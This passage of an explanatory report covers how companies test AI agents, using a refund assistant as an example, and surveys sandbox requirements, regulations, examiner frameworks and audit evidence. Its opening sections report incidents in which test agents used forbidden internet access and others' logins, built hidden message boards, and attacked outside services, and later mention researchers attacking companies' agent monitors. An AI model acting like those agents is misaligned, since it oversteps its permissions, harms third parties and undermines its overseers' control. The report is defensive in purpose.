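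Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's failure to act on several warnings before the attack. An internal team noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity took down the software service on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber-security tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by the next day. Those leading the response had not understood what the first board meant. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because staff also needed a rule for when to stop a test.

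### Requirements for a safe test environment

A refund assistant is much less likely than a hacking agent to attack another company, particularly with its normal safeguards on. But some of the failures above began with ordinary mistakes about connections and permissions, which any company can make. If a tester accidentally connected the retailer's sandbox to the live payment system, 3,000 successful test runs at an average refund of $60 would pay out $180,000, even if the assistant handled every request correctly.

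The table turns the incidents into checks that the retailer should complete before the first run.

| Requirement | Why it matters | Check for Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Network access closed by default | Anthropic's models had a connection that the testers didn't know about | Try to reach the internet, the bank and the live order system from inside the sandbox; every attempt should fail |
| Dummy credentials and data | OpenAI's agents found and used working logins that belonged to other people | Try the sandbox login on the live payment system, which should reject it |
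| No real third parties as targets | A fictional company shared its name with a real one | Confirm that test emails stay in the mock outbox and that every bank, courier and customer is invented |
| Tasks with an acceptable way to finish | Agents looked for other routes when tasks were impossible | Have a person complete each task, or confirm that "pass this to a clerk" counts as a correct answer |
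| Live monitoring | AISI's alert came from general security software three days after the first action | Make a harmless forbidden request and time how long staff take to notice |
| A stop control | OpenAI's staff saw a problem and let the test continue | Stop a full-sized test and confirm that every agent loses access to its tools |
| A plan for notifying people | The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip more than two months later | Keep current contacts for the bank, the supplier and anyone else a test could affect, and rehearse a call |

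Testers should look for indirect connections as well as direct ones. OpenAI's agents had no direct route to the internet, but the service that supplied their software did. OpenAI tested its sandbox beforehand but missed the flaws that the agents used. It now puts separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider group of computers, so a failure in one layer doesn't open the other. The retailer could likewise block outgoing traffic both in the sandbox settings and at its own firewall.

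Closing the network makes a test less realistic. AISI wanted its agents to have the tools that a human attacker could download, and Anthropic has called for wider discussion of how to weigh this realism against the risk. For a refund assistant, testers can usually copy the few pages it needs, such as the returns policy and some courier tracking pages, into the sandbox. If a task needs a live site, they can open access to that site alone and block form submissions. Shadow running with a read-only login can cover the remaining differences later.

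Monitoring has to run during the test, and somebody needs the authority to act on it. OpenAI now uses software to check a model's written reasoning and actions, and it estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders to its most serious alerts must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The retailer could adopt the same rule, since wrongly interrupting a sandbox test wastes only some time.

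AISI's response shows the value of being able to stop agents quickly. Its staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They could not undo the three days of activity before the alert, so they worked with GitHub, where most of it had taken place, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users involved.

A notification plan should name who decides that an incident has happened, who contacts the people affected and how soon. Anthropic identified its first three cases on July 24 and contacted the organisations on July 27, but had still not reached one of them when it published its account. The retailer should also preserve the trajectories and settings before anyone repairs the system. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models and safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning developed, and whether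 the proposed repairs address the cause. Investigators can't do this if the retailer has overwritten the logs. Some developers are opening their systems further. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic now gives METR researchers the same access as employees.

### Why a recommender needs a shorter list

Testers can run much of Version A's test plan offline, using copies of old requests. Version A has no payment tool, so its tests don't need a mock bank, dummy payment credentials or a drill in which staff stop it halfway through a refund. If a test goes wrong, staff can delete the advice before anyone uses it.

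Several of the requirements still apply. The network should stay closed because even read-only tools can leak data. Testers should invent the customers or remove personal details from the old requests, since a leak would otherwise affect real people. They should also monitor outgoing traffic, and they need a notification plan if they use any real data.

The shorter list of precautions is safe only if Version A can't change anything. OpenAI's agents were supposed to use the internal service only to obtain software, but they could also write to it, which let them create a message board. Testers should try to write, upload and submit through each of Version A's lookup tools before they drop the other precautions. If any attempt succeeds, Version A needs the full list until someone removes that access.

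### Counting incidents

Case reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The failure rate would be almost 2% if those cases came from 10,000 deployments, but about 0.02% if they came from a million. Nobody knows how many deployments there were, or how many companies kept their failures private.

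Even reports that include the number of runs can give very different rates. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's first review found breaches in 6 of 141,006, or about 0.004%. The two organisations used different tasks, models and definitions of an incident, and AISI's agents had internet access by design. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The retailer cannot use either rate to estimate how often Version B will make a wrong payment.

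Incident counts also depend on who has looked and when. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, lists three breached organisations because it dates from before Anthropic disclosed the fourth case. METR (2026) initially scanned its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone, but few organisations publish such results.

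Published cases are an especially poor basis for comparing systems that recommend with systems that act. People notice a deleted database within minutes, and the agent may report the deletion itself, but harm from bad advice often goes undetected. A collection of cases will therefore overrepresent deletions relative to bad advice, even if bad advice does more harm in total.

Case reports also leave out most of the failures that a safeguard prevented. The public knows about the volunteer who rejected the harmful code only because AISI investigated its own agent. The retailer can track such failures in its own system by logging every payment that a limit blocks, every wrong refund that a clerk rejects, and the total number of requests. If the payment system blocks 12 attempts to pay more than $200 without approval in a month of 10,000 requests, the assistant attempted a forbidden payment about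 once in every 830 requests.

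## What laws and official guidance require

Few current testing rules were written with AI agents in mind. Most cover a field, such as lending or medicine, or an older kind of software, such as automated trading. Whether a rule applies to an agent may depend on the agent's use, its power to act, or both.

A regulator or court can penalise a company that breaks a binding rule. Official guidance carries no penalty of its own, but an inspector may refer to it when judging whether a company took reasonable care. Some laws require an outside audit, as New York City's does for certain hiring software.

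### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a binding EU law from 2024, bases its main testing duties on what a system is used for. Its definition of an AI system covers both software that produces recommendations and software that makes decisions. A system is high-risk if its developer intends it for a listed use, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or deciding who receives public benefits. Systems that form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

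The bank's loan assistant from the earlier example is therefore high-risk whether it advises loan officers or decides alone. Neither version of the refund assistant is on the list, even though Version B can pay out money, so the Act doesn't require anyone to test either one.

Ordinary consumer law still applies to refunds. If an EU customer cancels an online purchase within the withdrawal period, the retailer must refund the money within 14 days, although it can wait for the goods or for proof that the customer has sent them. If the assistant misapplies this rule and the customer is wrongly refused a refund, the retailer has broken the law, whether or not a clerk approved the refusal. Testers should write test cases for each legal deadline and entitlement as well as the retailer's own policy.

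The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. Those for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. For systems in regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028. Most systems already in use when the duties begin will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a bank added a payment tool to its loan adviser in 2028, that might count as such a change, and the bank would then have to meet the full duties.

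#### Testing, robustness and oversight

Under Article 9, the provider must test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. The Act doesn't set the numbers, so the provider must choose them. The bank might require 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of recommendations are wrong, which a test of about 630 independent cases would meet with at most two errors. It would also need thresholds for different groups of applicants, because the overall error rate can be low even when errors are frequent in one group.

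The provider is usually the company that develops the system and releases it under its own name. A company that only uses the system has lighter duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee it and keeping its logs for at least six months. But a company that uses a system can become its provider by changing the system's purpose. For example, if a bank buys a general office agent and uses it to assess loan applicants, the bank takes on the testing duties.

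Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Robustness includes coping with faults in the system's surroundings, such as a tool that fails, and cybersecurity includes resisting outsiders who try to change the system's behaviour or output. The same duties apply to systems that recommend and systems that act, but those that act need extra tests to meet them, such as the test for duplicate payments.

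Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so what a provider must do depends partly on whether the system can act. An agent that may be halfway through a payment, for example, is harder to stop safely.

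The Article doesn't require providers to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A provider could try to comply with a training course and an on-screen warning, but an experiment with planted errors would give much better evidence that the oversight works.

#### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must do one of the following:

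- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already completed
- look for patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing proper human review
- prepare for an assessment

Software that sorts loan documents by type would probably qualify for the exemption, but software that recommends approving or refusing the loan probably would not, because its purpose is to influence the decision. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's finances or behaviour. The bank's loan assistant profiles applicants, so it remains high-risk even if it can't change anything. A provider that relies on the exemption must record its reasons before release.

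### When advice counts as a decision

A company may describe a system as advisory even though its staff follow nearly all the advice. European data protection law, US rules for federal agencies and US medical rules each account for this reliance differently.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a credit score could be such a decision. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

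The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were concerned that a narrower reading would leave applicants unprotected, because the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

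The GDPR allows fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the decision.

The court didn't say how much reliance is too much. The share of planted errors that a bank's officers catch can help answer that question, but, as with approval rates, how often they agree with the assistant doesn't settle it. Catching 60% of the errors would be some evidence that the officers make their own decisions, which would be hard to argue if they caught only 5%. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement must also be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

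The ruling probably matters less for refund decisions, because losing a $60 refund is unlikely to affect a customer as significantly as being refused a loan.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets a similar rule for US federal agencies but not for private companies. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if an official reviews its output.

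Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results the agency expects in real use. The agency must also assess the system's impact, monitor the system, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

The memorandum also addresses suppliers that keep their models and data secret. An agency can send its own queries and examine the answers, or give the supplier test data and get the results back. Sending its own queries gives stronger evidence, because a supplier that has seen the test cases could adjust the system to pass them. The testing rule doesn't set separate tests for systems that can act, so an agency buying a payment agent would have to add its own.

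#### Medical advice that a doctor can check

Under a US law from 2016, some software that advises doctors is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules don't apply to it. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to health professionals and let them independently review the basis of each one, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. It also can't analyse medical images or certain signals from the body.

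The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The guidance explains binding law but is not itself binding. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unusual patient data. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

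Software for emergencies generally doesn't qualify for the exemption, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A sepsis alert would therefore probably be a medical device, even though it only warns staff. Software that adjusts a drug pump by itself doesn't qualify either, because it carries out a treatment instead of recommending one.

The FDA's condition is that a doctor can check the advice, while the SCHUFA ruling depended on how strongly lenders relied on the score. Doctors in the Pakistan trial had time to consult other sources, but many still followed faulty advice. A hospital should therefore test whether its doctors catch errors, even if the software shows the full reasons for its advice and the FDA doesn't regulate it as a device.

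### Trading rules that depend on the power to act

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which binds investment firms that use automated trading, makes the clearest distinction between recommending and acting. It separates algorithms that decide which shares or other assets to trade from those that send orders to the market. Its testing requirements do not apply to an algorithm that only makes investment decisions if people carry out the resulting orders manually.

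The reason is that a faulty algorithm sending orders can disrupt trading across the market before anybody notices, while a trader who has to enter each order slows the damage.

The exclusion probably doesn't cover an agent that needs a person's approval before it acts. If a trader presses a button and the software then sends the order, a person has intervened but the execution is still automated. The full testing duties would therefore begin when the software starts drafting actions for approval, even if it can't yet act alone.

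The required tests closely resemble the plan for Version B.

| Duty of an investment firm | Equivalent at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading | Run Version B in a sandbox |
| Check that it works correctly with the exchange's systems | Test it with the bank's real message formats |
| Set limits before release on the number, price and value of orders | Set the $200 limit and the daily ceiling |
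| Test each year with twice the highest volume of the past six months | If the busiest day brought 800 requests, test with 1,600 |
| Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once | Cancel every payment that has not yet gone out |
| Have a designated person authorise each release or substantial update | Get sign-off again when the supplier changes the model |

The emergency control can cancel pending orders but can't undo completed trades, so the limits set beforehand are still necessary. The regulation predates today's language models and doesn't cover refund desks, but it shows that regulators have already required such tests for software authorized to act.

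### US guidance for banks

US bank regulators have long expected banks to test the models they use for decisions such as lending. In April 2026 they replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. Under the guidance, banks should use their existing risk management to decide what controls such systems need.

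Because of this exclusion, the guidance can cover only part of a system. Suppose the bank's loan assistant uses a language model to read an application and then calls a conventional credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that uses it. The bank could validate the scoring model thoroughly and still make bad decisions because the agent enters the applicant's income incorrectly.

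Even for conventional models, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies that issued the guidance don't treat it as enforceable. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Some of its principles would still be useful for agents. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, they can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. They also compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and consider further analysis before using it for a new purpose. If a bank lets a model that has only recommended loan decisions start making them, it is using the model for a new purpose, so good results from its recommendations wouldn't be enough.

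#### A framework for examiners

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed part of this gap with *Super Intelligence*. The paper presents a framework to help OCC examiners assess banks' use of AI, particularly generative and agentic systems. Its title doesn't refer to machines more intelligent than people, but follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official US documents.

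The framework bases risk on the possible consequences of a failure, the amount of control given to the system, and the degree of human oversight. The technology's sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The framework is one of the few official documents that consider both a system's use and its authority to act.

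The OCC's framework sorts systems into four illustrative tiers, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 4 has the lowest risk and covers systems that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The bank's loan adviser sees applicants' financial data, so it wouldn't belong in Tier 4 even if officers made every decision. It would move towards Tier 1 if the bank let it decide alone.

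The OCC's framework mentions testing methods including attacks by testers and the use of language models as graders, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Examiners may also consider whether reviewers have the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an action. Having to approve a large number of actions can undermine that review. For agents, the framework adds minimal permissions, limits on how often they can act, emergency stops, and tested ways to continue without the system and to compensate customers.

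Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that, according to the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or it changes when a supplier updates it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.

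The framework imposes no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks still have reason to read it, because examiners may use it to choose their questions. Examiners had begun asking about the subjects it covers before the OCC published it. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say three US regulators are asking what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace the agents' decisions, and how staff can shut the agents down. A bank could answer most of these questions with the results of permission tests and stop drills.

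### Rules for testing on real people

A company may need permission to test a system on real people before launch. Article 60 of the AI Act allows providers to test systems with a listed high-risk use in real-world conditions, under certain safeguards. The provider must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval. In many cases, the provider can assume approval if the authority hasn't answered within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time.

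It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A system that only advises on loans can easily meet this condition, because a loan officer can ignore its advice. An agent that decides alone can meet it if the bank can reopen wrong refusals and offer those applicants a loan. An agent that sends money the bank can't recover would probably not meet it, so the bank would have to change the payment process or test that step only in a sandbox.

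Memorandum M-25-21 lets US agencies exempt a pilot from the minimum practices, including pre-deployment testing, if the pilot is limited in size and length and the agency's chief AI officer tracks it. Where possible, people should be able to choose whether to take part. The exemption makes it easier to collect evidence from real use, but an agency that lets an untested pilot system act would be relying on the pilot's small scale to limit the harm.

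US bank regulators haven't settled how to treat such experiments. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked for advice on how examiners can distinguish controlled experiments from unsafe adoption. A staged release plan could help a bank show that its experiment is controlled if the plan includes a cap on payments, written conditions for each stage and an end date.

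### Guidance written for agents

Several governments have published guidance specifically for AI agents. None of it is binding, and most of it starts from the risk that agents will change things.

Six cyber-security agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, give the strictest advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend sandbox tests, simulated attacks, evaluations throughout development, and rehearsals of what to do if an attacker takes over an agent. They also advise preventing agents from writing to their own logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

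The agencies also warn that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible with current evaluations, because results can change with minor differences in wording and the tests only partly reflect real conditions. Until methods improve, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Under this advice, a good test score alone would not justify giving an agent more authority.

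It is debatable whether Version B meets this standard. Its payments are small and capped, but it handles customers' personal data and can move money. Other official bodies are more willing to accept agents with such authority. The FCA is helping firms test payment agents on real customers, and the OCC's framework discusses stronger controls for high-consequence uses without telling banks to avoid them. Starting with store credit, as suggested earlier, would bring the retailer closer to the six agencies' advice.

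The test environment may also need protection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) focuses on cyber-security uses and covers higher-risk tests in which agents can run code, use credentials or reach networks, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, to use credentials they can quickly revoke, and to test the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying on instructions or the model's own safeguards to contain an agent.

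Singapore's framework is less restrictive. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes a guide for organisations that build or buy agents. Under the guide, organisations first choose suitable uses and limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data. They then decide when a person must approve an action, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train its users.

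The technical controls include baseline testing and restricting the agent to approved services. The framework recommends checking whether the agent completes the whole task, follows the organisation's policies and uses its tools correctly, so comparing only its final answers with an answer key would not be enough. The framework doesn't set pass marks. When MDDI launched it in January 2026, the ministry said that the responsible authority was still developing separate guidelines for testing agents, and that it would revise the framework in response to feedback.

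#### NIST's work on agents

NIST is at an earlier stage. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), it asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents. The request covered only agents that can cause lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots and systems that look up information but are not set up to act autonomously, unless they directly affect the security of agents.

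This distinction, based on the power to act, is clear and suits a project about agents being hijacked to do damage. It would be a poor guide to what needs testing, because it leaves out most read-only recommenders, which can also leak data or give slanted advice. The request also asked how far companies had got with ways to undo or roll back an agent's unwanted actions, so a company can't assume that a product's "undo" feature follows an established standard, and should test it.

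NIST has since published more specific advice on agents' identities and permissions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. A separate system should decide what the agent may do, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

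Testers can turn most of these principles into permission tests, such as trying to edit a log entry from the agent's account. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, so a supplier can't yet cite a finished guide as proof that its agent meets the principles.

NIST and two US security agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover agents that bypass their operators' controls without being told to. One practice is to confirm that an incident is contained before letting the agents resume work, which OpenAI failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face. The practices are for developers of the most advanced models, but any company could apply the containment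 check to its own sandbox.

### Gaps left by each approach

Rules based on what an agent is used for can miss agents with dangerous permissions. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover a programming agent that can delete a company's whole database, unless the company also uses the agent for something on the list. The retailer could also let Version B pay refunds without limit and not come under the Act's testing duties.

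Testing rules that apply only to systems that can act can leave out systems that give harmful advice. For example, Regulation 2017/589 has no testing requirement for an algorithm that recommends bad investments to traders who enter the orders by hand. Other financial rules may protect the clients, but they don't require the same tests of the software.

The OCC's approach avoids both gaps by considering consequences and autonomy together, but it leaves more to judgement. A tester can find out in minutes whether a login can send a payment, and a lawyer can usually tell whether a use is on a list. But two careful examiners could disagree about how serious the consequences of an agent's failure would be, so a company can't be sure in advance which controls examiners will expect.

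A company that no specific rule covers can still follow parts of the rules written for others. The retailer could set thresholds in advance as Article 9 requires, test limits and emergency stops as investment firms do, and measure how far its clerks rely on the assistant. These steps would give it evidence about the failures most likely to lead to a complaint, though they would not prove that it has complied with every law.

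### The rules compared

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | What triggers it | Test evidence named | Difference made by execution authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products | Use | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance; accuracy, robustness and security | Doesn't usually decide whether the duties apply, but affects the oversight needed |
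| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Yes | Real-world testing of a system with a listed use | An approved plan, consent and oversight | Actions must be reversible |
| GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling | Yes | A significant decision made solely by automated means, including a score that others rely on strongly | No specific tests; evidence of real human involvement helps | None is needed; advice can count as a decision |
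| FDA guidance on decision support (2026) | No, but it explains a binding law | Medical use, and whether a doctor can review the basis of the advice | A description of the method, data and validation results | Software that carries out treatment can't use the exemption for advice |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Yes, for investment firms | Automated trading | Separate test environment, exchange tests, preset limits and yearly stress tests | Decisive; algorithms whose orders people carry out by hand are excluded from the testing duties |
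| US guidance on banks' models (2026) | No | Use of conventional models in banking | Validation, comparison with real outcomes and monitoring | None; it excludes agentic AI altogether |
| US framework for bank examiners (2026) | No | Consequences, autonomy and human oversight | Attack tests, model graders, and tested stops and fallbacks | Raises the risk and may lead to stronger controls |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | Pre-deployment tests that reflect expected real-world results | Not needed; advice can be high-impact |
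| Guidance from six cyber-security agencies (2026) | No | Use of AI agents | Sandbox tests, simulated attacks and evaluation at several levels of autonomy | More access requires tighter limits; people approve high-impact actions |
| Singapore's framework for agents (2026) | No | Use of AI agents | Baseline tests of tasks, policy compliance and tool use | Companies limit the agent's powers and set approval points |
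| US standards work on agents (2026) | No | Mainly agents that can change things outside themselves | No pass marks yet; the identity principles suggest permission tests | Decisive for the scope of the security request |

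## What auditors ask to see and what organisations can show

Even if no law requires the retailer to test its refund assistant, an insurer, a business customer or an auditor may ask for proof that it did. Because they did not watch the tests, they rely on the evidence file to check them. This file is a dated collection of plans, results, logs and sign-offs.

### The evidence file

The file starts with the test plan and proof that the plan predates the results. A typed date doesn't prove this, so the retailer might send the plan to its auditor before testing or keep it in a system that records every change.

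The team also has to list every run of the test, including those it abandoned. Suppose an assistant passes if it makes at most five wrong refunds in 3,000 cases. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.4% would have about a 2% chance of passing a single run. If the team ran the test ten times and reported only the best result, that chance would rise to about 19%.

Auditors also ask for the exact versions of the model, the instructions and the tools. The team should keep the full text of the instructions and record the dated version of the model, because a supplier can change the model behind a product name. With these details, an auditor can rerun 50 of the cases and see whether the results are similar.

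The team records whether each test case came from a real request, an incident, a tester's imagination or the supplier. It also records who saw the case before the test, because the supplier could have adjusted the assistant to pass it. An auditor can check for this by bringing cases that nobody at the retailer or the supplier has seen.

The raw trajectories let the auditor check the grading. Huo and colleagues recommend indexing them by task, date and outcome, so that she can find all the failed gift-card refunds, for example, without reading everything. If she regrades only 60 randomly chosen runs and agrees with every grade, up to about 5% of the grades, or 150 of 3,000, could still be wrong. To confirm that there were no more than five wrong refunds, she needs to recalculate all 3,000 from the payment records. Trajectories also contain customers' names and addresses, so the retailer has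 to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

For each failure, the team records what happened, the suspected cause, the fix and the result of the retest. Huo and colleagues report that even the best models have only modest accuracy at finding the step where a long run went wrong, so a person should check any cause that a model suggests. The retest should include the cases that passed before, because a new sentence in the instructions can fix one refund and break another.

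Some problems will remain at launch. For example, if the team hasn't tested how the agent handles gift cards, a manager can accept that exception in writing, on condition that clerks handle them until a set date. Without an end date, the exception can easily become permanent.

The person who signs off should be able to refuse, so a project manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is a poor choice. The sign-off should list the versions it covers, and the file should list the changes that will require a retest. An auditor can then compare the dates of all later changes with the dates of the tests. If the supplier replaced the model in May and the last test was in March, the sign-off no longer applies.

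Huo and colleagues also advise organisations to report how thoroughly they tested, as well as how many tests the agent passed. The retailer's counts of tested hazards and tool-call sequences would show how thorough its testing was.

### Extra records for an agent that acts

All of this applies to both versions of the assistant. Version B also needs four more kinds of record, while the only addition for Version A is proof that its login can't change anything.

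| Record | Contents | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What the assistant's login allows, who granted each right and when | Compare it with the current settings of the payment system |
| End-state comparisons | The database, ledger and outbox before and after each test run | Look for changes that the task didn't require |
| Stop and rollback drills | The time of the stop command, the last action after it, and how long recovery took | Ask staff to repeat the drill while she watches |
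| Action log | Every tool call, amount, recipient, approval and result | Compare it with the bank's records |

The action log should be tamper-evident, which means that nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a trace. One method uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code. The system calculates the hash of each log entry from that entry and the hash before it:

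hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

If someone changes a $900 refund to $90 in entry 12, the hash of entry 12 no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the retailer should send the latest one to its auditor every day.

This method reveals changes to entries but not actions that the system never logged. An auditor can find those only by checking the log against a record that the assistant doesn't control, such as the bank statement.

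### One claim from hazard to sign-off

Suppose the retailer claims that Version B pays no refund above $200 without approval. The invented records below show how an auditor could trace that claim through the file.

| Date | Step | Record |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Hazard | The assistant could pay a large refund that no clerk has approved |
| March 3 | Rule | The payment system must refuse any payment that takes the refunds on an order above $200, unless a clerk has approved that order, amount and recipient |
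| March 3 | Threshold | No forbidden payment may succeed |
| March 9 | First test | Testers attempt 40 forbidden payments; the system refuses 37 but accepts three in which smaller refunds add up to more than $200 |
| March 11 | Fix | The payments team makes the system add up all refunds on an order |
| March 12 | Retest | The system refuses all 40 |
| March 12 | Log | The payment system's log shows 40 refusals, and the ledger shows that no money moved |
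| March 16 | Sign-off | The head of finance approves this version of the payment rules |

The failed test on March 9 makes the file more credible because it shows that the testers tried hard enough to find a fault. A file with no failures may mean that the system is very good, that the tests were easy, or that someone left out the bad results.

After launch, the auditor can check the claim against real payments. She should start from the bank's records and look for the approval behind each large refund, because if she started from the assistant's log, she would miss any payment not recorded there. With about 500 large refunds a month, a simple program can check that each one has an earlier approval for the same order, amount and recipient, made from a clerk's login and not the assistant's.

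Even if the claim is true, the clerks' approval may offer little protection, because they might approve every large refund without reading it. A claim that clerks catch at least 85% of wrong large refunds would need different evidence, such as the results of an experiment with planted errors.

The main claim about Version A, that its advice is usually right, is harder to audit than the claim that Version B stays within its payment limit. A single unapproved payment of $201 would disprove the claim about Version B. The file for Version A is shorter, but the auditor has to rely more on the people who graded the advice.

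### Checking a process and checking a control

An auditor can confirm that the retailer has a written procedure for approving refunds, but a company can have one and still pay refunds that nobody approved. To find out whether the control works, she can try to issue a $201 refund without approval.

In a review METR published in March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In another METR review, published in October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Both companies had monitoring, so an auditor who asked only whether it existed would have missed these weaknesses.

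Accountants have long made a similar distinction when they report on the security of software suppliers. In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor assesses the design of a company's controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months. A retailer that buys an agent should therefore ask which type of report the supplier has and whether it covers the agent.

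ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation manages its AI. A certificate applies to the management system, not to a product. The auditor may look at test records to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. A company could hold a valid certificate and sell an agent that gets one refund in 20 wrong, if it had assessed and accepted that risk as its procedures require.

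The certificate also has a scope, which may be limited to one department or product line. The company must list the standard's controls in a statement of applicability and justify any it leaves out. A buyer can ask for this statement to see whether it includes testing and event logs.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published by the same international bodies in 2025, explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI systems. It can help a team plan its tests and use the same terms as its auditor. But a supplier that says it followed this guidance has described how it tested without giving the results.

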